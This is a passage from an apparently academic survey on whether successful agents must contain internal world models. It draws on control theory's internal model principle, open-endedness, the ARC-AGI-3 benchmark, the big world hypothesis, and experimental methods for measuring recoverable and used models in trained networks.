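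The condition's failure to meet the third requirement matters most. Changing the network's weights doesn't change what the environment requires of it. A heater with a gain of 2 still needs a power of 5 to hold a temperature of 10, so the network doesn't need to store anything about the environment. The condition meets the fourth requirement because the environment's laws stay fixed, but everything else about the environment stays fixed too, so the network can use a constant like the preset rule's 1/2. On the fifth requirement, strictness, the condition excludes the integrator if success means zero error and leaks are allowed. Otherwise, it admits memoryless controllers with high gain.

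A researcher could try to repair the condition as Medrano-Cerda does, by holding the copy fixed and varying only the rest of the controller. For a linear controller, his proof shows how to use the matrices of the plant and the controller to separate the part that must contain the copy. Nobody has a comparable method for a trained network. The researcher would have to find the model among the weights before deciding which weights may vary, so the condition would assume that the model exists, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

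## Open-ended environments as the replacement

Nobody can list all the ways an agent's surroundings might change. One alternative to a list is an open-ended process, which keeps generating new environments. An agent that coped with all of them could hardly have stored a separate answer for each. However, a theorem has to cover every member of some family of environments, and an open-ended process doesn't specify such a family.

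### What "open-ended" means

The term "open-ended" became prominent in research on artificial life. In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet some minimum standard before they reproduce, their evolution must create new ways to meet it, they must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit their complexity. In 2023, Sigaud and colleagues gave a definition that doesn't mention evolution. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will still produce something new to that observer.

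Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make "new" precise. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be designs, programs or environments. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts artifact number T, and L(t, T) is the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

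- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

So there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead, but seeing more of the sequence always makes it easier to predict. A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and has nothing left to learn. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because the past kinds don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

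### No family and no standard of success

The heater shows that an environment can meet the definition while requiring very little of an agent. Suppose somebody tosses a coin each morning and moves the target up or down by one degree. The observer predicts that the target will stay where it was on day t, so the expected squared error on day T is T − t. This grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the sequence of targets is open-ended. Yet with the gain fixed at 2, the preset rule u = r/2 reaches every target exactly, provided the heater can also cool.

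Now suppose the coin decides whether the gain rises or falls by a factor of 1.1. If the observer predicts the logarithm of the gain, this sequence is open-ended for the same reason. The preset rule fails on it, while the integrator succeeds on every heater. Only this sequence requires a stored state, yet both count as open-ended, because the definition concerns how well an observer predicts and sets no standard of success for an agent.

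We could add a requirement of low regret in every environment the process produces. If "every" means those produced so far, the list is finite and a large enough lookup table can cover it. If it means every environment that could ever appear, the requirement may be impossible to meet. For example, suppose a world has two buttons, and one of them gives a reward at each step. For any agent that doesn't choose at random, there is a sequence of rewarded buttons on which it is wrong every time. At each step, the rewarded button is the one the agent doesn't press after its failures so far. An agent that chooses at random still gets at least half its presses wrong, on average, on some sequence.

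The process may also depend on the agent. POET, a program from 2019, evolves environments alongside the agents that train in them, so two agents can end up facing different environments. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage". In their example, a self-trained Go program can produce successive policies that are open-ended for human players, yet remain vulnerable to attacks simple enough for amateurs to use.

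### Fixing the generator

The simplest repair is to hold fixed the program that generates the environments and require low regret on every environment it can produce, so that "for every member" has a definite meaning.

In unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a program chooses the environments in which an agent trains. One version chooses the environments where the agent's regret is largest, while the agent is trained to reduce that regret. If both succeed, the agent learns a minimax-regret policy, whose largest regret is as small as possible.

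The trader from the town square could be in either of two environments and can't tell which before deciding. In one, the band plays by order, and in the other, the police have closed the square.

| | Band plays | Square closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open the stall | pays 0.6, regret 0 | pays −1, regret 1 |
| Stay at home | pays 0, regret 0.6 | pays 0, regret 0 |

A trader who opens with probability q has an average regret of 0.6(1 − q) when the band plays and q when the square is closed. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.375. Someone who knows the payoffs but not the band's effect can work it out from this policy. If opening earns A on average when the band plays, then q = A/(A + 1), so A is 0.6 and the chance of a crowd is 0.8.

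Minimax regret can therefore reveal as much as the switching points did under distribution shift, but only about the environments that determine the worst case. Suppose the generator can also produce a fair, which the trader recognises on arrival and where opening earns 0.3. A trader who always skips the fair has a regret of 0.3 there. The largest regret is still 0.375, so the policy is still minimax-regret, and it reveals nothing about the fair. A designer that always picks the environment with the largest regret would also not need to include the fair in training. A theorem could close this gap by requiring the lowest achievable regret separately for each group of environments that the agent can distinguish from the others.

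Bauer and colleagues (2023) trained their Adaptive Agent (AdA) on a very large generator, a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, and favoured tasks from which it could still learn. AdA came to solve a growing range of tasks held back from training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. Larger agents and larger sets of tasks both widened that range. Novelty began to level off after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA only finitely open-ended. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can solve every terrain it can generate.

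A set of 25 billion tasks requires less variety than it might seem, since 35 independent yes-or-no settings give more than 34 billion combinations. As with the million one-step goals, the relevant count is the number of different behaviours the tasks require.

Later work shows another weakness of generated tasks. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that developers can have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles may cover the whole range so densely that the model hardly has to adapt to a new one. The foundation believes that this has happened with frontier models, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its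 reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither that numbering nor ARC-AGI.

A team from NVIDIA won the foundation's 2025 competition with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It used generated puzzles and trained its network further at test time. If the network's weights change for each puzzle, the fixed system is the network and its training procedure, so a theorem would have to be about the two together.

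### Requiring fast adaptation

A less demanding condition lets the agent fail for a while in each new environment, as long as it soon does well. Zhu points out that past transitions help an agent identify an unknown environment even when it sees the complete state. An agent that adapts therefore has to carry something over from what it has seen. This leaves open whether it must carry over a model or only a way of learning one.

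Control theorists face the same question when the exosystem's frequency is unknown. Suppose the target is a sine wave v whose frequency ω may be anything from 1 to 2. It obeys v'' = −ω²v. A controller can respond in three ways:

| Part that copies the signal | What it stores | Frequencies with zero final error |
|---|---|---|
| One oscillator at frequency 1 | One amplitude and phase | 1 only |
| Eleven oscillators, at 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2 | An amplitude and phase for each | Those eleven |
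| One oscillator with adjustable frequency | Amplitude, phase and frequency | All from 1 to 2, if the adjustment converges |

The adjustable oscillator is an adaptive internal model. Its equations have the form

z'' = −θz + (terms that vanish with the error), θ' = (terms that vanish with the error).

Once the error is zero, these equations become z'' = −θz and θ' = 0. They match the exosystem if we count ω², which is constant, as part of its state. The adaptive controller is therefore another case of the internal model principle, with a larger exosystem. If the assumptions of Wonham's easier assertion hold, a controller that receives only the error must have a different state for each frequency it can handle. This requires the wave's amplitude to be nonzero, since a signal that is always zero has no frequency to detect. The earlier limit on linear controllers doesn't apply to the adjustable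 oscillator, which is nonlinear because it multiplies two of its own states, θ and z.

The argument determines much less about how the controller finds the frequency. Two controllers may adjust θ by different rules and still behave identically once the error is zero. A controller needs some procedure that brings θ to the right value, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The theorem does require a copy of the law that the environments share and a place to store whatever differs between them.

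The shared law is still essential. If the frequency rises steadily, a controller that stores a constant frequency will lag behind unless it also models the rise. If the rate of that rise changes, the controller needs to model that change too. Each added model still assumes that something one level up is fixed, so the argument fails for a process that changes at every level.

"Fast" also has no meaning unless we specify a family of worlds. Suppose each new world has twelve buttons, one of which always gives a reward, and each button is equally likely to be that one. Any agent that avoids repeating failures makes 5.5 wrong presses on average, whatever order it tries the buttons in. That average is a reasonable standard because we know how the worlds differ. If the rewarding button could move according to any rule, there would be no comparable figure, and every learner would fail in some worlds.

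### Assuming the world is always bigger

Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" of 2024 holds that the world is much bigger than any agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy and should keep updating an approximate one. In many common tests, the agent is bigger than its world. The Atari games need only 128 bytes of working memory, while a well-known network that plays them, small by today's standards, has over 1.7 million adjustable weights.

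In a big world, an agent has to choose what to learn. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes this as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Savage had already thought that his own theory of Bayesian decisions did not apply in big worlds, as *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) notes. Leung uses finite automata to study learning in such worlds.

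Limiting an agent's capacity helps a theorem by excluding huge lookup tables, but it can also exclude the model. For example, an agent with room for 5,000 bits can't store the 15,200-bit transition table of the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, so no theorem could show that it does.

A smaller case is the agent that sees a target once on a ring of twelve squares and must later press the matching button. With only four distinguishable memory states, it can be right for at most four of the twelve starting squares, or a third of the time. If all squares carry the same reward, any four are equally good. If some carry much higher rewards, the best agent remembers those and ignores the rest. So a partial model can be necessary, but the rewards determine which part of the world it covers.

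This makes it harder to say what all good agents have in common. Under an assumption that rules out unnecessary memory, Nayebi proves that agents whose regret goes to zero on the same tests must draw the same distinctions wherever those distinctions matter for decisions. But agents with four memory states on the ring can't get their regret to zero, and two equally good ones may remember different squares.

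Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their agent is a finite part of a larger computation, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. No such agent, however large, can produce every sequence of behaviour. They also prove that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning.

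The second result applies to an objective called interactivity, not to ordinary reward, although it resembles what a theorem about continual adaptation would need. In the version that Lewandowski and colleagues use for training, interactivity is the total prediction error the agent would have made if it had stopped learning, minus the error it makes while it keeps learning. An agent that stops learning has the same error in both cases, so its score is zero by construction.

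In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, so there is no outside world to model. Deep linear networks sustained their scores by producing wave-like sequences of actions that a fixed predictor could follow only for a short time. Deep ReLU networks failed to sustain theirs. An agent can therefore score well on this objective by learning to predict itself, so interactivity alone doesn't force it to model anything else.

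An agent in a big world may not need to keep learning to achieve ordinary success. Once the heater's integrator has settled, its stored value can stay the same for as long as the target and the gain do, however large the city outside is. The size of the world matters only if the task depends on more of it than the agent can store.

Being part of the world also limits what an agent can predict. *Embedded World-Models*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, compares the difficulty to the liar paradox. For example, if someone wires a lamp to do the opposite of whatever the agent predicts, the agent can't predict the lamp correctly, however much memory it has.

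### The five requirements

The three repairs fix different parts of the raw idea:

| Requirement | Open-endedness alone | Fixed generator, minimax regret | Fast adaptation | Big world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation lies outside the supposed model | Not always | Yes | Yes | Unclear, as the agent is part of the world |
| One fixed system | Not required | Yes, after training | Yes, counting the learning rule | Only the learning rule |
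| Rich variation | Not guaranteed | Depends on the generator | Only if hidden differences change the best action | Only if the task depends on it |
| Something stays the same | Not specified | The generator's rules | The law the environments share | Not specified |
| Strict success | No standard | The worst regret may still be large | Yes, after a stated time | The best score for a given capacity is rarely known |

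Open-endedness can fail the first requirement because the artifacts may be the agent's own successive policies, as they are in Hughes and colleagues' discussion of AdA and AlphaGo. In that case the policy varies, although it is the part that should contain the model.

Fast adaptation works best, but only when someone has also specified the family of environments, so it supplements a fixed generator. For example, the generator could produce heaters with hidden gains and targets with hidden frequencies, and the agent could be required to bring the error to zero within a stated time. An agent that reached zero and stayed there would need to store something about both the gain and the frequency. This condition is close to the one in the control theorem, but it is no longer very open-ended.

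Learnability doesn't guarantee the fourth requirement. Past artifacts can help the observer only if the sequence has some regularity, but the agent may have no use for that regularity. For example, the heater's daily targets follow a simple rule, but a controller that reads each new target can ignore the rule.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The ARC Prize Foundation scores players by how few actions they need compared with people, and doesn't count reasoning steps or the use of other software as actions.

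The designers tried to make the games unlike one another, but all the games rely only on basic ideas such as lasting objects, simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and the notion that some objects pursue goals. A pair of games failed the novelty check if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If both solutions are 1,000 lines long and already as short as possible, the joint program can't be much shorter than 1,000 lines, so the pair fails only if the solutions share nearly all their code. Two games that shared 80 per cent of their code would pass, so the games could still have many rules in common that an agent could learn.

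People can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. Scores have risen quickly since then, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. In a like-for-like comparison on the Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

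Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. TNW reports that it still scored 96.7 per cent with this harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and to a setting called compaction. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

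The comparison between harnesses is weak evidence that these systems use some stored state, since changing what a model can carry over changes its success. It doesn't show what that state represents, which could be a correct rule of the game, a list of failed moves or a plan that happened to work.

Counting actions does exclude some kinds of blind search. Suppose a game has ten switches, each controlling one lamp, and the player must match a displayed pattern. A program that records every pattern it has seen but treats them as unrelated may have to go through all 1,024. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the rules of an earlier preview competition, which ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Programs could take up to 96,000 steps per game, so this search would have fit within that limit, but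 it would do badly under the present scoring.

But a player can be efficient here without a model of the panel, by pressing each switch in turn and pressing it again if the lamp no longer matches. This takes at most 20 presses, and the player only has to remember which switch comes next and what the last press did. A system trained on many switch puzzles might apply this routine by rote and score the same as one that had worked out the wiring.

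Recordings of human play leave the same question open. The official ARC-AGI-3 release includes replays of people's games, which show their moves but not what they thought the rules were. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) therefore collects think-aloud reports from people as they work out how the games behave and what the goal is.

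## Testing a candidate by experiment

Unlike a theorem, an experiment covers only the networks that somebody trained, not every system that meets the condition. It can therefore refute the claim that every network meeting the condition must contain a model, since one counterexample is enough, but it cannot prove the claim. If twenty trained networks meet the condition and all contain a model, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and another training method might produce more of them.

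A researcher can test a condition in five steps, each of which has a typical error. They choose an environment whose dynamics they know, train the same architecture with and without the condition, match the networks' performance on an ordinary task, measure the recoverable model and the used model, and repeat everything with different random seeds.

### Choosing the environment

Small artificial worlds suit these tests because researchers can know the true dynamics and compare a recovered model with them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each chain is defined by a table of probabilities. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses variants of the board game Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards under different rules.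 *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a single known map of cities for several tasks, including ones about distances and angles.

A researcher can easily choose a world whose dynamics the agent doesn't need. On heaters that differ only in speed, for example, the preset rule r/2 gets a perfect score. The researcher can check for this by writing the best rule they can think of that contains no model and scoring it before training anything.

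They should also decide in advance what counts as a model. *MetaOthello* describes a working definition in interpretability that treats a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the present state. A network could meet this definition by tracking the board, even if nobody could extract a rule from it for how the board changes.

### Training with and without the condition

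The two groups of networks should differ only in the condition, but the networks that meet it often also get more training data. A network trained on a thousand heaters may do better than one trained on a single heater because it had a thousand times as much practice. Holding the total amount of training constant fixes this but creates a smaller problem, since each heater then gets a thousandth of the practice. The researcher therefore has to vary the number of environments and the amount of training separately.

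It also helps to have a second control group whose environments vary as much as the main group's, but in features such as the heaters' speed, which don't change what the agent has to do. If this group does as well as the main group, the benefit may come from variety in general rather than from the particular condition.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of training. Ghosh trained models on data with varying amounts of random action, and also tested them on seven altered layouts without retraining. On the three layouts that rearranged space, models trained with the least randomness typically had prediction errors 1.9 times as large as on the original layout, and those trained with the most had errors 5.3 times as large. When only the transition rule changed, errors stayed about the same at every level of randomness. More randomness had greatly improved predictions of adversarial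 behaviour, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests would get a misleading picture of the condition.

### Matching performance

Ghosh's ratios compare each model with itself, so a model with a very small original error can have a large ratio and still be the more accurate one. Comparing networks that differ in competence is similarly misleading. In the 20-state experiment by Richens and colleagues, the recovered model became more accurate as the agents' average regret fell, so a condition that only produces better agents will also appear to produce better models.

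One remedy is to compare the networks when they have the same score on the ordinary task. However, a network's internal states can keep changing after its score has settled, and they differ from layer to layer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) tried to read an agent's current subgoal from each layer of a six-layer transformer. Accuracy rose from 30 to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network, and in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps it fell again near the output. Measuring one layer at one moment could therefore suggest a difference between two conditions only because one group had trained for longer. It is safer to measure all the layers throughout training and then compare the networks at equal scores.

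### Measuring the recoverable model

The researcher can use the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues or Nayebi's lotteries with agents that accept goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) offers another method for agents that assign each action a value, meaning the total reward they expect to follow from it. Suppose an action brings no reward of its own but leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 2 to the agent, with no discount for delay. If the agent values the action at 7.6, then 10p + 2(1 − p) = 7.6, so the agent's values imply that the first state has probability 0.7. With more possible outcomes, the researcher needs the agent's values for more goals, because each goal gives one equation.

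For continuous worlds, the theory behind this method requires infinitely many goals. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, four goals about the fingertip's position were enough in practice. A new policy trained only inside the extracted model was close to optimal on three goals that the original agent had never trained on.

A behavioural measure can go wrong when the environment supplies the answer while the agent acts. Suppose an observer lets a controller settle and computes the heater's gain as r/u, the target divided by the final power. Even the memoryless controller u = 100e passes this test, with an error of only 0.01, because the heater keeps supplying the error signal. The goals that Richens and colleagues set for the agent avoid this problem by making it commit on its first move.

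### Measuring the used model

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from a network's internal states. But the probe may compute the fact itself. For example, the ring agent must press one of twelve buttons after the lights go out. If its memory holds only the starting square and the elapsed time, a flexible probe can learn to add the two and report the target's current square perfectly, although the agent's memory doesn't contain the sum. Richens and colleagues note that the model could be in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Running the same probe on an untrained network, or directly on the inputs, shows how accurate it can be without anything the network learned.

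The researcher must then alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Gibson and colleagues did this with transformers trained on a limited set of Markov chains. They took the vector that one layer produces while the network reads a sequence from chain A, and replaced it with the vector from a sequence generated by chain B. The network began to predict according to chain B's table, even though it was still reading chain A's sequence. The vector is therefore a used model in the sense of this comparison, but it contains little information. It mainly identifies which chain is running, while the tables themselves are in the weights.

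Richens and colleagues warn of a circularity: requiring consistent responses nearly assumes the model. In an experiment, this is a problem only if consistency affects which networks the researcher studies. The researcher can avoid it by choosing networks solely by training condition and ordinary score, testing all of them, and reporting every failure.

The search for the right internal state can also be circular, in a less obvious way. Suppose the researcher tries 1,000 places in the ring agent's network, with two trials at each. A random alteration produces the predicted button one time in twelve, so about seven places will pass both trials by luck. The researcher should find the place with one set of trials, write down which button each alteration should produce, and then check those predictions on new trials. Two further controls are useful. Swapping in a state from another run with the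 same target position should change nothing, and a random change of the same size should produce the predicted button no more often than chance.

### Repeating over seeds

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and sometimes also which solution the network finds. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on about 94 Markov chains, varying only the seed. Some networks soon learned a method that works on any chain, while others hadn't learned it after 50,000 training steps. An average over all 64 would describe neither group, so it is better to report each network separately. If the two outcomes were equally likely, three runs would all agree one time in four, and a researcher with only three runs could easily mistake that agreement for a reliable effect.

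### Linear regression with more and more tasks

The best-studied experiments that vary the richness of training concern in-context learning, where a network infers a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. Much of the later work builds on *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), which trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network received up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x plus some noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it.

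Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a fixed pool of M lists and varied M while holding the total at 128 million sequences. Each task appeared about two million times when the pool held 64 tasks and about 3,900 times when it held 32,768.

They compared the transformers' predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One is given the whole pool and weights each task by how well it fits the examples, which is the best possible method for tasks from the pool. The other, ridge regression, assumes only that the numbers in w come from a bell curve, and is the best possible method for new tasks. For example, suppose the tasks are straight lines and the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3. Given many examples from a line with slope 2.2, the first predictor settles on 3, the nearest slope in the pool, while ridge regression settles close to 2.2.

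With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the predictor that knows the pool and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task without adding tasks, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra data moved the network towards the predictor that knows the pool when the number of tasks was below this threshold, and towards ridge regression, on both old and new tasks, when it was above. In a smaller network the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't change it.

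This is a good example of separating richness from the amount of data. It is also awkward for a selection theorem, because the predictor that knows the pool does better than ridge regression on the training tasks. Good performance on those tasks therefore can't force the general solution. Something about the training process favours it. If the condition instead required the best possible performance on all tasks, including new ones, the network would have to make the same predictions as ridge regression.

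### What sets the threshold

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found it in three settings, including one where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the threshold also appears when the training tasks have more structure, and doesn't depend on the tasks used for testing. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the two regimes in a simplified mathematical model, where the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls if there are many.

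The main qualification is that the general solution may not last, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off between loss and complexity, which favours memorising only after enough training. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a formula for a model of documents about D topics with a vocabulary of K words. After N documents of T words each, the specialised solution's loss is still about DK/(2NT) above its final value. With 100 topics, a vocabulary of 1,000 words and ten million words of text, this excess is 0.005. Doubling the number of topics doubles the text needed to reach the same excess, so the general solution can prevail for longer.

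This explanation suggests that every network should eventually memorise. But Carroll and colleagues found that transformers above the threshold never stopped using ridge regression, and they do not explain why.

Gibson and colleagues find two thresholds in the number of Markov chains. Below about 94 chains, the network goes straight to memorising. Between 94 and about 7,000, it learns the general method first and later replaces it with memorising. Above 7,000, it appears to keep the general method, probably because it can't store that many tables. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from the time before memorising takes over, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, that time would be four times as long at 5,250 chains as at 3,500.

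The first threshold depends on how fast one part of the network learns the general method compared with how fast another part memorises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, without changing the architecture or the data, the threshold about doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The number of environments needed therefore depends on the network as well as the environments, so a theorem that required a certain number would also have to specify the network's size and how it learns.

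The number of tasks may also be the wrong measure. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by low-dimensional subspaces, roughly the independent directions in which tasks vary. It shows that this kind of diversity lets a network handle tasks from regions where it had no training examples. This definition resembles Paunonen and Pohjolainen's count of independent inputs.

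None of these results shows that more variety makes a network store more of the world. In the experiment with Markov chains, the memorising network stores the tables, while the general one looks up what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. If state 4 has occurred ten times and state 7 followed it six times, the general network predicts state 7 after state 4 with a probability of about 0.6. Greater variety therefore replaced a stored model of particular chains with a method for estimating any chain. The city experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* comes closer to testing whether variety leads networks to represent the world in the same way. In that experiment, networks trained on single tasks represented the map in quite different ways, and training on several tasks made their representations more alike.

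The evidence in earlier sections doesn't answer the question for weight noise or adversarial inputs. The studies of flat minima measured performance on new data, and Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with people, without an ordinary classifier as a control. Raventós and colleagues varied weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. More weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed for the general solution but also made performance worse, so the networks weren't equally competent. To test either condition properly, a researcher would have to compare networks that perform equally well and look inside them for a model of an environment with known dynamics.

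### A hypothetical comparison

The heater illustrates how to read the results of such a test, using invented numbers. A researcher trains 80 networks with memory, 20 under each of four conditions, all for the same number of episodes. The networks see the target and the temperature but not the gain. All of them end with an error below 0.06 on a heater with a gain of 2, and those trained on varying gains must also stay below 0.06 at every gain from 1.8 to 2.2.

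For the first measure, an observer computes each heater's gain from the final power, and the researcher averages the error over heaters with gains from 1.8 to 2.2. A network that has learned the preset rule scores 0.10. For the second measure, the researcher waits until a network is holding a heater with a gain of 2.2 at 10 degrees, then replaces its entire memory with the one it had when holding a heater with a gain of 1.8. If the memory stores the required power, the power should jump from 4.55 to 5.56. The second measure is the percentage of this jump that occurs.

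| Training condition | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain always 2 | 0.10, 0% | 0.10, 0% | 0.01, 95% |
| Gain always 2, speed varies | 0.10, 0% | 0.10, 0% | 0.01, 95% |
| Gain always 2, noise added to weights | 0.10, 0% | 0.10, 0% | 0.01, 95% |
| Hidden gain from 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.01, 95% | 0.01, 0% | 0.01, 95% |

Result A supports the claim that hidden gains force a network to store a model. The group with varying speeds had just as many different heaters, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference.

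Result B counts against the claim because these networks meet the condition without storing anything. The observer can recover the gain only because the networks react strongly to small errors, as u = 100e does.

Result C leaves the claim open. Every group has the stored value, perhaps because this architecture holds values by default, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute it to the hidden gains. The researcher could repeat the experiment with an architecture that doesn't favour integrators.

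Even Result A can't be interpreted without the individual scores behind its average of 95 per cent. If each of the 20 networks scores about 95, the claim has survived the test. If 19 score 100 and one scores 0, that one network is a counterexample. It can't have zero error at every gain. If it did, it would need different powers for identical inputs, and a full swap of its memory would have changed the power. It must be relying on a small remaining error, so the researcher could tighten the limit of 0.06 and rerun the test.
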